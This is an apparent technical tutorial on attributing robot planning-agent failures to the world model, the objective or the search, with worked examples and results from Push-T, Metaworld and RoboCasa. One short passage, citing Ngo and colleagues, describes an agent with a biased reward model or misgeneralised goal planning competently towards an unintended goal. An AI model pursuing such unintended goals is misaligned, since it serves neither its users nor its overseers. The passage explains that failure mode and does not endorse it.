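# Attributing a planning agent's failures to its world model, its objective or its search

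## The three parts of a planning agent and how each can be wrong

A planning agent chooses its actions by predicting their outcomes. Its world model predicts what follows from an action and includes the agent's estimate of the present state. Its objective is the score the agent itself uses to rank outcomes. Its search proposes sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted score. Robot arms that plan from camera images, chess programs and route planners all have these three parts.

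When a planning agent fails, an observer sees only the result, such as a block in the wrong place or a driver who arrives late. The same result can come from a wrong prediction by the world model, a wrong score from the objective, or a search that missed a good plan, and each needs a different fix. Attributing the failure means finding out which part caused it.

### One planning cycle

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that plans from camera images. In one of its tasks, Push-T, the agent controls a round pusher that must move a T-shaped block to a given position on a simulated table. The agent first turns the current camera image into an estimate of the state. The search then generates a batch of action sequences, each a list of pusher movements. For each sequence, the world model predicts step by step how the table would end up, and the objective scores that predicted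 end state (lower is better). The search uses the scores to generate a better batch. After a fixed number of rounds, the agent picks one sequence, carries out the first few actions, takes a new image and starts again.

Engineers call this loop model predictive control. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the same three parts in an architecture that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022: a world model, a cost module and a planner that carries out only the first step of the best-scoring plan. Other planners carry out more steps before replanning. In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), the agent completes the whole plan, which covers 25 time steps of the simulator.

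Replanning helps because a fresh image lets the agent correct errors in its last prediction. In a task called Wall, where the agent must go through a door into another room, Zhou and colleagues' planner succeeded in 74% of trials when it carried out a single plan without new observations and in 96% when it replanned. On Push-T the gain was smaller, from 86% to 90%. Replanning also makes failures harder to diagnose, because the actions come from several plans and the investigator has to find the planning round that went wrong.

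A planning agent's objective can be learned instead of written by hand. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models for the present state, the step from one state to the next, and the reward. The reward model is PlaNet's objective, and it can be wrong after training, just as the predictions can.

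### The cross-entropy method

Most of the image-based planners in this field search by the cross-entropy method, a general technique for optimisation and for simulating rare events to which de Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005), in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method*, give the standard introduction. It works like this:

1. Draw a batch of action sequences at random. Each number in the plan comes from its own bell curve, which at the start usually has its centre at zero.
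2. Run every sequence through the world model and compute its predicted cost.
3. Keep the cheapest few sequences, the "elites", and discard the rest.
4. Move the centre of each bell curve to the average of the elites, set its width to their spread, and draw a new batch.

After the last round, the planner returns either the lowest-cost sequence it found or the centre of the final curves. The difference can matter because the centre is an average plan whose cost the planner may never have computed. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, studied a Push-T planner that carries out the final centre.

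The planner evaluates 9,000 sequences to produce one plan, drawing 300 in each of 30 rounds and keeping ten each time. These are a tiny fraction of the possible plans. A Push-T plan consists of 30 two-dimensional movements, or sixty numbers, and even if each number could take only two values, there would be about 10^18 plans. The method therefore has to narrow its search to a promising region early, and it can choose the wrong one.

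Suppose, as a toy case, that a plan is a single number and the planner tries to minimise its squared distance from 3. A first batch of six draws might be −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.7. The best two are 1.1 and 1.7, so the next batch comes from a curve centred on 1.4 with a spread of 0.3. If the best two draws in that batch are 1.7 and 1.9, the centre moves to 1.8 and the spread shrinks to 0.1. The curve is moving towards 3 but narrowing too quickly to reach it, and it will stall at about 2. Larger batches make such a stall rarer but do not rule it out. Maes and colleagues point out that the method is not guaranteed to find the best plan when the objective has several local minima, and that it gets harder to use as the number of possible actions grows. Computing time also limits the search. Zhou and colleagues' planner needed 53 seconds to produce one plan with only 100 sequences in each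 of ten rounds.

### Latent world models and goal images

A latent world model predicts a summary of a future camera image rather than every pixel, because predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation and most pixels do not matter to the task. The model has two parts, an encoder and a predictor. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The predictor takes an embedding and an action and outputs the embedding to expect next. Zhou and colleagues used DINOv2, a vision network already trained on large collections of images, as their encoder. DINOv2 divides each image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches and describes each patch by 384 numbers. They trained only the predictor, on recorded episodes, by comparing its output with the embedding of the actual next frame. The recordings need no rewards or task labels.

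The user then specifies a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. Write $o_0$ for the current image, $o_g$ for the goal image and $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$ for a candidate sequence of actions. The planner computes

$$\hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad \text{cost} = \lVert \hat z_T - \mathrm{enc}(o_g) \rVert^2 .$$

The planner encodes the present state, rolls the predictor forward through the actions, and measures how far the predicted end state is from the encoded goal. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used this method on real robot arms, measuring distance with absolute instead of squared differences and training the predictor on about 62 hours of robot video. In reaching tasks, the arm came within 4 cm of its goal. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a family of larger robot world models, also uses the cross-entropy method to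 search for the actions whose predicted result is closest to a goal image.

Evaluations often use a later frame of a recorded demonstration as the goal image. As *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) notes, this guarantees that some sequence of actions reaches the goal. The demonstrator's own actions also give the investigator a plan known to work.

Distance to a goal image is a convenient but crude objective. The version in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) averages squared differences over 256 patches with 1,280 numbers each. All 327,680 differences have the same weight, so a patch of bare table counts as much as a patch that shows the block. The encoder supplies both the state estimate and the space in which the objective measures distance. If it gives nearly the same numbers for two different positions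 of the block, both the state estimate and the objective suffer.

### Three costs and three errors

Telling the faults apart requires three separate measures of how bad a sequence of actions is. Let $a$ be the sequence, $\hat y(a)$ the outcome that the world model predicts for it, and $y(a)$ the actual outcome. Let $J$ be the objective that the agent tries to minimise, and $U$ what the designers or users want minimised.

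- The predicted cost, $c(a) = J(\hat y(a))$, is the agent's objective applied to the predicted outcome. The search has nothing else to go on.
- The real-outcome cost, $c_{\text{real}}(a) = J(y(a))$, is the same objective applied to what actually happens when the agent carries out the plan.
- The intended cost, $c_{\text{int}}(a) = U(y(a))$, is what people want minimised, applied to what actually happens.

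On Push-T, Jia and colleagues compute the predicted cost from the predicted final embedding and the real-outcome cost from the embedding of the simulator's actual final image. The intended cost is either failure or success, and one of their criteria for success is that the block ends within 20 units (on a canvas 512 units wide) and 20 degrees of its goal.

Suppose a driver follows a navigation app along the main road to the airport, takes 60 minutes and misses the flight. A colleague who left from the same place at the same time took the back road and arrived in 40 minutes. The main road is the executed plan, $e$, and the back road is the reference plan, $r$, which is known to succeed in the same situation. At least three different apps could have sent the driver down the main road.

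One app predicts both drive times correctly but, to save computing time, compares only routes along major roads, so it leaves out the back road, which it would have ranked first. Another app compares both roads, but its traffic data are stale, so it predicts 30 minutes for the main road, which is jammed. The last app has perfect traffic data and compares every road, but it minimises distance rather than time. It correctly predicts that the main road will take 60 minutes and picks it anyway because it is shorter.

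| Fault | Predicted cost, main / back | Real-outcome cost, main / back | Intended cost, main / back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search error | 60 / 40 min | 60 / 40 min | 60 / 40 min |
| World-model error | 30 / 40 min | 60 / 40 min | 60 / 40 min |
| Objective error | 25 / 32 km | 25 / 32 km | 60 / 40 min |

The driver experiences only the last column, which is the same in every row. The other two columns separate the cases, and they give the definitions:

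- Search error: $c(r) < c(e)$. The agent's predicted cost favours the reference plan, but the search found neither that plan nor an equally good one.
- World-model error: $c_{\text{real}}(r) < c_{\text{real}}(e)$, yet $c(e) \le c(r)$. The objective would rank the real outcomes correctly, but the predictions lead it to rank them wrongly.
- Objective error: $c_{\text{real}}(e) \le c_{\text{real}}(r)$, although $c_{\text{int}}(r) < c_{\text{int}}(e)$. The objective fails to put the better plan first even when it is applied to real outcomes.

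Several parts can be faulty at once, which is why an investigator has to make these comparisons in a fixed order.

The definitions all concern rankings, so an inaccurate prediction counts as a world-model error only if it changes how the candidates are ranked. Jia and colleagues write the predicted cost as the real-outcome cost plus an error, $c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a)$, and observe that an error shared by all candidates does not change which one is chosen. For example, a navigation app that underestimates every drive by ten minutes still picks the right route.

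### Why the cause decides the repair

Ng's Stanford lecture slides, *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with an autonomous helicopter. The engineers build a simulator, choose a cost function (squared distance from the desired position) and run a learning algorithm that looks for the controller with the lowest cost in simulation. The controller then flies much worse than a human pilot. The engineers must decide whether to improve the simulator, change the cost function or change the algorithm. Each could take months, and that work may be wasted if the fault lies in another part.

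More search is the easiest fix to try, and it is the right one for a search error. The app that skipped the back roads only needs to include them. But if the app with stale traffic data searches more widely, it finds more roads and tends to rank highest those whose driving times it underestimates most. It might switch from a route with a predicted time of 30 minutes to a lane that it predicts will take 28 minutes but that really takes 75, making the drive 15 minutes longer. This is excessive search, in which the predicted result improves while the real result gets worse.

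Jia and colleagues measured the effect of making the search four times larger. On Push-T, where most failures were search errors, the number of episodes solved with the DINO-WM world model rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks where the predictions misranked the plans, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number solved went from 45 to 43. With a second world model, the number solved rose from 27 to 34, an increase that chance could explain. The extra computing therefore helped little, if at all, on Metaworld, though these results don't show that it did harm.

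In machine translation, a better search can make the output worse. A translation system scores possible outputs by probability and normally searches only a small part of them. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a search that always finds the highest-scoring output. For more than half of the sentences in their test set, that output was the empty translation. The usual search produces readable text partly because it misses the highest-scoring output.

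A better world model does not always improve planning. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, made a predictor 81 times larger and found that it could guide planning no further ahead than before. They then replaced the predictor with the simulator itself, which makes no mistakes, and looked five steps ahead. Success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The score was at fault, because closeness to a distant target is a poor measure of progress when the way there includes a detour, such as positioning the gripper before a grasp. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, reports a similar case, in which a planner reached 94% of nearby goals and 26% of distant ones. The cause was not the predictor's horizon, size or training, which are the usual explanations.

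Ngo and colleagues add that a better world model can make matters worse if the reward model is biased, because more accurate predictions let the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. They raise this when discussing goal misgeneralisation, where an agent trained on a correct reward keeps its competence in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal.

### Terms that differ between papers

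"Search error" means much the same thing in every field, but the meaning of "model error" varies. In translation research, *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) defines a model error as a case where the model gives a worse translation the higher probability. The system ranks its outputs by that probability, so in a planning agent this would be called an objective error. Roboticists usually use "model error" to mean a wrong prediction about the physical world. *IMWM* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by contrasting search failures with "prediction failures".

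Jia and colleagues use "scoring failure" for any case in which a candidate the planner tried has a predicted cost no higher than the known solution's. The term covers both world-model errors and objective errors, and only the real-outcome cost can separate them. The word "objective" is also ambiguous, because machine-learning papers use it for the quantity that a network minimises during training. A latent world model's training objective is its prediction error, often with an added term that keeps the embeddings from all becoming alike, while the planner's objective is the distance to the goal.

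"Objective mismatch" is the term most likely to mislead. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, coined it for the gap between training a world model to predict the next step accurately and needing it to produce good control. The reward in their experiments is correct. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical result in which small one-step errors compound over a long prediction and the procedure that optimises the agent's behaviour exploits them. An agent that fails this way has an error in its world model, which rewriting its objective would not fix.

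## Assigning a single failure: a reference plan and three comparisons

The definitions of the three errors all compare the executed plan with a plan that works. To apply them to a failure, an investigator must obtain a working plan and its costs, then make the comparisons in a fixed order. Most of the effort goes into the preparation. The test labels every failure, including those that no change to the planner would have prevented, so the investigator must first exclude those cases.

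### What to rule out first

When a plan's outcome can vary from run to run, a good plan sometimes fails through bad luck. For example, a delivery robot may take the best route and find a van parked across it. One can check for this by repeating the plan several times from the same starting point. A plan that fails half the time has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten successful repeats suggest that the original failure was a rare event. If the results do vary, the test should use average costs over repeated runs instead of the cost of a single run. In *MachineLearning-Lecture19*, a transcript from the Stanford course, Ng compares a human pilot with a learned helicopter controller by the average reward each collects.

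Failures caused by the planner's own random draws are search failures, and the test should detect them. For example, a planner that uses the cross-entropy method can fail with one random seed and succeed with the next.

Repeated runs are informative only if they start from identical conditions, which is hard to ensure even in a simulator. In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, Jia and colleagues found that restoring only the simulator's state moved the end point of a known solution by 1.2 cm, while two full resets gave exactly the same end point. Success required the robot's hand to end within 5 cm of its goal, and in one task it stopped just outside that limit, at 5.0 cm.

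A robot can also fail because its hardware did not carry out the commands. When Ng presented the helicopter diagnostic, a student pointed out that the hardware might be altering the control signals, in which case the engineers would blame the simulator for a mechanical fault. Ng had seen this happen on other robots and could not think of a good test for it. A partial check is to rerun a plan that used to work on the same hardware. If it now fails, the hardware or the surroundings have changed. The world model is supposed to predict what follows from a command, so a regular discrepancy, such as a motor that always turns a little less than commanded, still counts as a world-model error, but a fault such as a loose cable does not.

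Some tasks cannot be solved by any plan the agent can form. In the official evaluation on Metaworld, the goal lies 100 steps ahead, while the planner's plans cover only 30. Jia and colleagues scored the expert's first 30 actions in the 44 episodes that failed, and those actions never had a lower predicted cost than the planner's candidates. The first 30 actions of a 100-step solution do not reach the goal either, so they cannot serve as a reference plan. The comparison therefore does not show which part failed, although the result resembles 44 faults in the world model or the objective. To get usable reference plans, the team built new tasks from 30-step stretches of the expert's recordings, choosing the stretch in which the object moved most. This fits the finding by Alrasheed and colleagues that their planners got useful guidance only for targets near the point where the prediction stops.

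If the agent replans, the investigator also has to isolate one plan. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, ran a planner on PointMaze, where it steers a ball through a maze. The planner succeeded in 77.1% of episodes when it carried out a single plan to the end and in 91.0% when it replanned from new observations. Both used the same world model, objective and search settings, so replanning was making up for bad choices. They use the single-plan runs only as a diagnostic, to measure how good one choice is before feedback corrects it. If only a replanned run exists, the investigator treats the planning round that went wrong as the failure.

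### Finding a reference plan

A reference plan has to start from the same situation, be a plan the agent could have chosen, and succeed when carried out. The easiest source is a recorded demonstration. On Push-T, Jia and colleagues replayed the demonstrator's actions and confirmed that they reached the goal in every task. On Wall, where the environment picks the goals at random and no demonstration exists, they wrote a script that moves the agent in straight lines to the door, through it and on to the goal. The script worked in all 64 tasks.

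The reference plan must be one the agent could have chosen, a requirement that is easy to overlook. The RoboCasa demonstrations came from people steering the robot by remote control, in different units and at a finer time scale than the planner uses. Jia and colleagues converted the actions to the planner's units, averaged them over blocks of five steps and clipped them to the planner's limits. They then ran the converted plan and used the frame it reached as the goal. If they had scored the raw actions instead, they would have faulted the search for missing a plan it could not have chosen.

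Ng (2018) points out in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a guide for engineers, that the reference plan only has to be better than the system's own output, not the best possible. This is still hard to achieve for some tasks. The helicopter team could do it because they had an exceptionally good pilot, and Ng warns that without one some of the diagnostics might not apply.

Where plans are easy to try, the planner's own candidates can supply the reference. With a small search on PointMaze, Zhang and Li executed all 64 candidates from the last round. At least one candidate reached the goal in 130 of 144 episodes, but the one with the best predicted score did so in only 81. In the other 49 of those 130 episodes, the planner ranked a failing plan above one that worked. However, if the planner executes its best-scoring candidate, a reference from the same list can never reveal a search error, because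 no other plan on the list can have a better predicted score.

### What to record

The test needs data that most planners throw away after each decision.

| Record | What the investigator uses it for |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's estimate of the state | Scoring the reference plan from the same starting point as the agent's candidates |
| The candidates | Checking whether the search tried the reference or something equally good |
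| The predicted outcomes | Finding where a prediction went wrong |
| The predicted costs | Comparing plans, and checking that the rescoring code gives the original numbers |
| The search budget (rounds, batch size, plan length) | Repeating the search on the same terms |
| The random seeds | Reproducing the exact draws |

The investigator has to compute the reference plan's predicted cost from the agent's own estimate of the state, even if that estimate was wrong. Starting from the true state would correct part of the agent's world model, so the result would no longer describe the agent that failed.

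The executed plan may also need scoring, because the log will not contain its objective value if the planner executes the mean of its final Gaussian distributions.

All of this can be done quickly. For each of 64 Push-T tasks and two versions of the search, Jia and colleagues stored 900 of the 9,000 candidates. They later executed all 115,200 stored candidates in the simulator in about eight minutes. They also recomputed the stored costs from the final round and got identical numbers. In another experiment, costs recomputed on a different type of graphics processor differed from the stored ones by up to 4 parts in 100,000. That difference matters only when two plans are nearly tied, so it helps to record the gap between their costs next to the label.

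### The three comparisons

Let $e$ be the executed plan, which failed, and $r$ the reference plan, which succeeded. As before, $c$ is the predicted cost and $c_{\text{real}}$ the real-outcome cost.

1. Compute the predicted cost of both plans. If $c(r) < c(e)$, the failure is a search error.
2. Otherwise, carry out both plans, or use the records if they have already run, and apply the agent's objective to the real outcomes. If $c_{\text{real}}(r) < c_{\text{real}}(e)$, the failure is a world-model error.
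3. Otherwise, it is an objective error.

The predicted-cost comparison comes first because the search can judge plans only by their predicted costs. If it returned the plan with the lowest predicted cost, the search did not fail, however bad the plan turned out to be. This comparison also needs no new run in the real world. Researchers in machine translation find search errors the same way, by comparing the scores of a reference translation and the system's output.

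The real-outcome comparison replaces the world model's predictions with what each plan actually led to, then checks whether the objective ranks the plans correctly. Ng describes an equivalent test for a program that recognises Siamese cats. In that program, a detector finds the cat and crops the photo, and a classifier then names the breed. To find out which of them caused a mistake, the engineer crops the photo by hand and runs the classifier on it. If the classifier is now right, the detector caused the mistake, and if it is still wrong, the classifier did.

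Every failure gets exactly one label, because the procedure asks at most two yes-or-no questions:

| | Real-outcome cost favours the reference | Real-outcome cost does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Predicted cost favours the reference** | Search error | Search error |
| **Predicted cost does not** | World-model error | Objective error |

Ties count as "does not". Ng uses the same rule, reasoning that a scoring function should give the correct output a strictly better score. The table omits the intended cost because the choice of plans has already settled that comparison, since the reference succeeded and the executed plan failed.

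The world-model label also sets a minimum size for the prediction errors. Let $\epsilon(a) = c(a) - c_{\text{real}}(a)$ again be the prediction error. If $c(e) \le c(r)$ while $c_{\text{real}}(r) < c_{\text{real}}(e)$, then

$$\epsilon(r) - \epsilon(e) \;\ge\; c_{\text{real}}(e) - c_{\text{real}}(r) \;>\; 0 .$$

The world model overestimated the executed plan, underestimated the reference plan, or both, by a combined total of at least the real difference between the two plans.

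Jia and colleagues work out the converse, which is how accurate a world model must be before its failures point to the search. Suppose the reference has a real-outcome cost of 0, each of the $N$ candidates has one of at least $\Delta$, and $\sigma$ is the scale of the prediction errors that differ between candidates. The failure then counts as a search error with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

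$$\Delta \;\ge\; \sigma\sqrt{8\ln\frac{2(N+1)}{\delta}} .$$

For 9,000 candidates and a probability of 95%, $\Delta$ has to be about ten times $\sigma$. The proof assumes that the errors are independent of the real costs and that the candidates are fixed in advance. The cross-entropy method violates the second assumption because it uses the predicted costs of one batch to choose the next. The formula is therefore only a guide for real planners.

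### A delivery robot with three faults

Suppose a robot carries parcels between two buildings and can take four routes. Its objective is to minimize the number of minutes a delivery takes. The people who run the site also want it to stay off the lawn, so their intended objective adds 10 to the number of minutes if the robot crosses the lawn. They treat any delivery that scores above 10 on the intended objective as a failure.

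| Route | Predicted minutes | Real minutes | Intended cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ramp | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Lawn | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Back door | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The robot has a fault in every part. Its map is wrong about the ramp, its objective leaves out the lawn, and its search examines only the corridor and the ramp. The reference plan is the route through the back door, because a staff member has walked the robot along it in 9 minutes.

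On the first day the robot compares predicted times of 12 minutes for the corridor and 8 for the ramp, takes the ramp and needs 20. The back door's predicted time of 9 minutes is longer than the ramp's 8, so this is not a search error. The back door would actually have taken 9 minutes, less than the ramp's 20, so the failure is a world-model error. The prediction was exact for the back door but 12 minutes too low for the ramp. That error reversed the ranking because it was larger than the real 11-minute gap between the two routes.

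The engineers correct the ramp's time to 20 minutes. The robot now takes the corridor and arrives in 12 minutes, which is better but still a failure. The predicted time through the back door is only 9 minutes, but the search never evaluated that route, so this failure is labeled a search error.

So the engineers extend the search to all four routes, and the robot drives across the lawn. The predicted times are 6 minutes across the lawn and 9 by the back door, and both are correct. The objective ranks the worse route higher even on real outcomes, so this is an objective error. After the engineers add a penalty of 10 for crossing the lawn, the robot uses the back door.

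| State of the robot | Route taken | Predicted cost, taken / back door | Real-outcome cost, taken / back door | Label | Intended cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Ramp | 8 / 9 | 20 / 9 | World-model error | 20 |
| Map corrected | Corridor | 12 / 9 | 12 / 9 | Search error | 12 |
| Search extended as well | Lawn | 6 / 9 | 6 / 9 | Objective error | 16 |
| Objective corrected as well | Back door | 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 | None | 9 |

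The intended cost falls from 20 to 12, rises to 16, and then falls to 9. The second repair made the deliveries worse even though its diagnosis was right. The search had missed a plan with a lower predicted cost, but the wider search found another whose predicted cost was lower still. An engineer who judged each repair by the next day's deliveries would have undone the second one.

The engineers could have avoided the setback by adding only the back door to the list of routes. The robot would have taken it at once, because 9 beats both 12 and 20. But the fault in the objective would have remained, and it would have shown up when someone added the lawn.

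### Ng's two tests

Ng starts the helicopter diagnostic from three assumptions: the simulator is accurate, the learning algorithm finds a controller that minimises the cost in simulation, and minimising the cost amounts to flying well. If all three held, the controller would fly the real helicopter well. Since it does not, at least one is false, and the slides give these checks:

1. If the controller flies well in simulation but not in reality, the problem is in the simulator.
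2. Otherwise, compare its cost with the human pilot's. If the human's is lower, the learning algorithm failed to minimise the cost.
3. If the human's cost is the same or higher, the problem is in the cost function.

Here the learning algorithm takes the place of the search, since it looks for a good controller in advance instead of a good plan at each moment. The bigger difference is that the simulator check comes first. It needs no reference plan, only a comparison of the prediction with what happened. The simulator is also the most likely cause of failure, at least for helicopters. In *MachineLearning-Lecture11*, when a student asked what had turned out to be wrong with the helicopter, Ng replied that it changed all the time but was quite often the simulator.

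On the delivery robot, Ng's order and the three comparisons agree at every stage, but they can disagree when an agent has several faults. Suppose the original map had given the ramp 9.5 minutes instead of 8. The robot would still have taken it, expecting a good delivery and getting a bad one, so Ng's first check would point to the map. But the back door's predicted cost of 9 would be below the ramp's 9.5, so the three comparisons would point to a search error. Both faults are real, and the two procedures find them in a different order.

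The comparison with the human has a more serious problem. Ng says that the engineers can measure the pilot's rewards either on the real helicopter or in simulation, but these are different quantities. Suppose the learned controller has a cost of 10 in both, while the pilot has a cost of 5 in reality and 15 in a simulator that models expert manoeuvres badly. The simulator passes the first check because it correctly predicts that the learned controller flies poorly. The pilot's real cost is lower than the controller's, which points to the learning algorithm, but the pilot's simulated cost is higher, which points to the cost function. The three comparisons use both measurements and correctly attribute the failure to the world model.

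Ng's later test, the "optimization verification test" in *Machine Learning Yearning*, does not use a simulator. In Ng's first example, a speech recognition system transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The system scores candidate sentences by their estimated probability given the audio, but it cannot score them all, because a 50,000-word vocabulary allows 50,000^N sentences of length N. If the correct sentence has a higher score than the output, the search failed to find it. If its score is the same or lower, the scoring function is at fault. The engineer repeats this for every error in a test set. If 95% of the errors come from the scoring function, even a perfect search could remove only about 5% of them.

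Two labels are enough for speech recognition because the sentence being scored is itself the output. A planning agent scores a prediction, so the test's result depends on whether it uses predicted costs or real-outcome costs. With predicted costs, the test identifies search errors but can't distinguish world-model errors from objective errors, while with real-outcome costs, it identifies bad objectives but can't distinguish search errors from world-model errors. Ng's book applies the test to a helicopter landing by comparing the reward of the human's trajectory with that of the algorithm's. If both are real flights and the simulator was wrong, the engineers would work on the learning algorithm even though it was not at fault. The three comparisons amount to running this test on predicted costs and then, if the search is not at fault, on real-outcome costs.

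*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) uses a test related to the simulator-first check on OGBench-Cube, where a simulated robot arm moves a cube. For each failed episode, the test compares the average predicted cost of the best candidates just before the agent acts with the same average at the start of the next planning round, after the agent has seen the result. If the second average is more than 5 times the first, the failure counts as a mismatch between prediction and reality. Of 52 failures with LeWorldModel, 35 were mismatches, which is 23.3% of all episodes. With the paper's own world model, mismatches fell to 2.0% of all episodes.

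The method does not need a reference plan, so it suits large numbers of failures, but it shows less about their cause. A large mismatch means that things went much worse than predicted, not that a better prediction would have led the agent to a better plan, because the search might not have found one. The two averages also come from the end of one search and the beginning of the next, so some rise is normal, and the threshold of 5 is a matter of judgement.

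### What the label depends on

A different reference plan can change the label. On the robot's first day, the lawn was also better than the ramp, with an intended cost of 16 against 20. Ng's rule allows any better plan as the reference, so the lawn could have been used. Its predicted cost of 6 is below the ramp's 8, so the same failure would have been labeled a search error instead of a world-model error. Requiring a reference that fully succeeds removes the ambiguity in this case, but two successful plans can also lead to different labels.

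Jia and colleagues measured how often the choice of reference plan changes whether a failure is labeled a search error. They replaced the known solution with other successful plans and checked whether the label stayed the same. On Push-T, most of the alternatives gave the original label in each of the 20 failures they checked, but these plans were small variations on the known solution, so some agreement was expected. The Metaworld result is more convincing because the alternatives came from other demonstrations, and 49 of 50 labels stayed the same. The one that changed depended on a 0.3% difference in predicted cost. With Push-T world models that the team had deliberately degraded, 170 of 187 labels stayed the same. Label changes are therefore uncommon in these settings, but not so rare that an engineering team should decide what to do next from a single result with a narrow margin.

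The label also provides little information about plans other than the two compared. As Jia and colleagues note, a search error means that the agent would have preferred a known good plan to the ones it tried. A larger search may still fail. When there is a ranking fault in the world model or objective, the search may also have missed some other plan that would have won.

One fault can hide another until the first is repaired. The robot's wrong map hid its narrow search, and the narrow search in turn kept the robot off the lawn. In a similar case, *IMWM* replaced a planner's learned world model with the true dynamics. Success barely improved, and on one task it fell. The remaining failures were search failures, at least with the original search budget and cost.

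Two faults can cancel out. Suppose the robot's map gave the lawn 15 minutes instead of 6, and its search compared only the lawn with the ramp, correctly timed at 20. The robot would cross the lawn, and the back door's predicted cost of 9 would make this a search error. Extending the search would fix it completely, because 9 is the lowest predicted cost of the four. But if someone later corrected the map, the robot would start crossing the lawn again. This case belongs in the top right cell of the table of labels, where the reference has the lower predicted cost but not the lower real-outcome cost. Only the real-outcome comparison can reveal such a case, so it is worth making even after the predicted costs have settled the label.

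Giving each failure exactly one label is thus a convenience that results from asking the questions in a fixed order. Ng acknowledges that order also matters when tracing errors through a self-driving car's software. Checking the pedestrian detector before the car detector can give slightly different results from checking them in reverse, but Ng considers either order a good enough guide to where to work next. Each of the delivery robot's three parts can be repaired or left alone, which gives eight combinations, and the value of repairing one part depends on which of the others have already been repaired.

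## The comparisons in use: robot planners whose failures were labelled one by one

Jia and colleagues applied these comparisons to several hundred failures of robot planners. They used published world models unchanged and checked for each failure whether the planner's predicted cost favoured a plan known to work. They also wrote down many of their expectations before running the experiments, which therefore tested whether the diagnosis could predict results as well as explain them.

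### Four simulators and three world models

The planners worked in Push-T, Wall, Metaworld and RoboCasa. The official success test on Push-T requires the block to be in place and the pusher to end at its own goal position. Metaworld and RoboCasa require both the object and the robot's hand to end within 5 cm of their goals. In every task the planner carried out a single plan without replanning.

The three world models were DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and V-JEPA-2-AC. JEPA-WM comes from Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, compared encoders, predictors, training methods and search methods for planners of this kind and combined the best choices. On these tasks, JEPA-WM has the same image encoder as DINO-WM but a different predictor. V-JEPA-2-AC is the billion-parameter model that Assran and colleagues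 ran on real robot arms. It was used only in RoboCasa, alongside a version of DINO-WM that also learned from recordings of real robots.

| Environment | World model | Tasks | Failures | Search errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 96 | 34 | 29 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 96 | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 112 | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 112 | 85 | 0 |
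| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 90 | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 90 | 10 | 0 |

The team based the labels on three measurements. They executed candidate plans that the search had considered, computed the predicted cost of a reference plan, and compared the costs of predicted outcomes with the costs of real ones.

### Push-T and Wall: the search missed good plans

Executing the candidates shows how many more tasks could have been solved by choosing better among them. On 64 practice tasks in Push-T, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded on 44, and at least one of the 900 recorded candidates succeeded on 47. Choosing perfectly would therefore have prevented only three of the 20 failures. In the other 17, the reference plan had a lower predicted cost than all 900 candidates, so the two measurements agree on every failure.

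The team then added 100 randomly altered copies of the reference plan, many of which no longer worked, to the candidates. With these included, the planner picked a successful plan in 63 of the 64 tasks using the same objective and world model. It could therefore identify a good plan among the candidates, but its search had not generated one.

Unlike the practice tasks, the 96 official episodes did not come from the models' training data. Most failures were again labelled search errors, 29 of 34 for DINO-WM and 23 of 28 for JEPA-WM. Jia and colleagues use a stricter test than the first of the three comparisons, since the reference must beat every candidate and not just the executed plan. Using the less strict test would not change any of the labels on these episodes.

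On Wall, the planner often stayed in the room where it started. In 19 of 25 failures, the scripted path through the door had at most half the predicted cost of the best candidate in the final round. The team did not record the earlier rounds, so a candidate with a lower predicted cost might have appeared there and changed some of these labels.

Zhang and Li tested the same released models on Push-T with the same search budget. With JEPA-WM, the last round of search contained a successful candidate in 68.8% of episodes, and the top-scored candidate succeeded in 66.7%. A perfect choice from that round would have raised the success rate by only 2.1 percentage points, which fits the diagnosis. But this does not show that the planner chooses well, because a random candidate from the same round also succeeded 66.7% of the time. In most episodes, the candidates in the last round either nearly all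 worked or nearly all failed.

### Metaworld: the predictions misled the objective

On Metaworld, the reference plan never had the lowest predicted cost in a failed task. In one task, the arm had to open a door. The planner's chosen plan had a predicted cost of 0.79, against 1.00 for the reference plan. The team turned the prediction back into an image, which showed the door open. In the simulator, the door opened only partway, and the real-outcome cost was 1.67.

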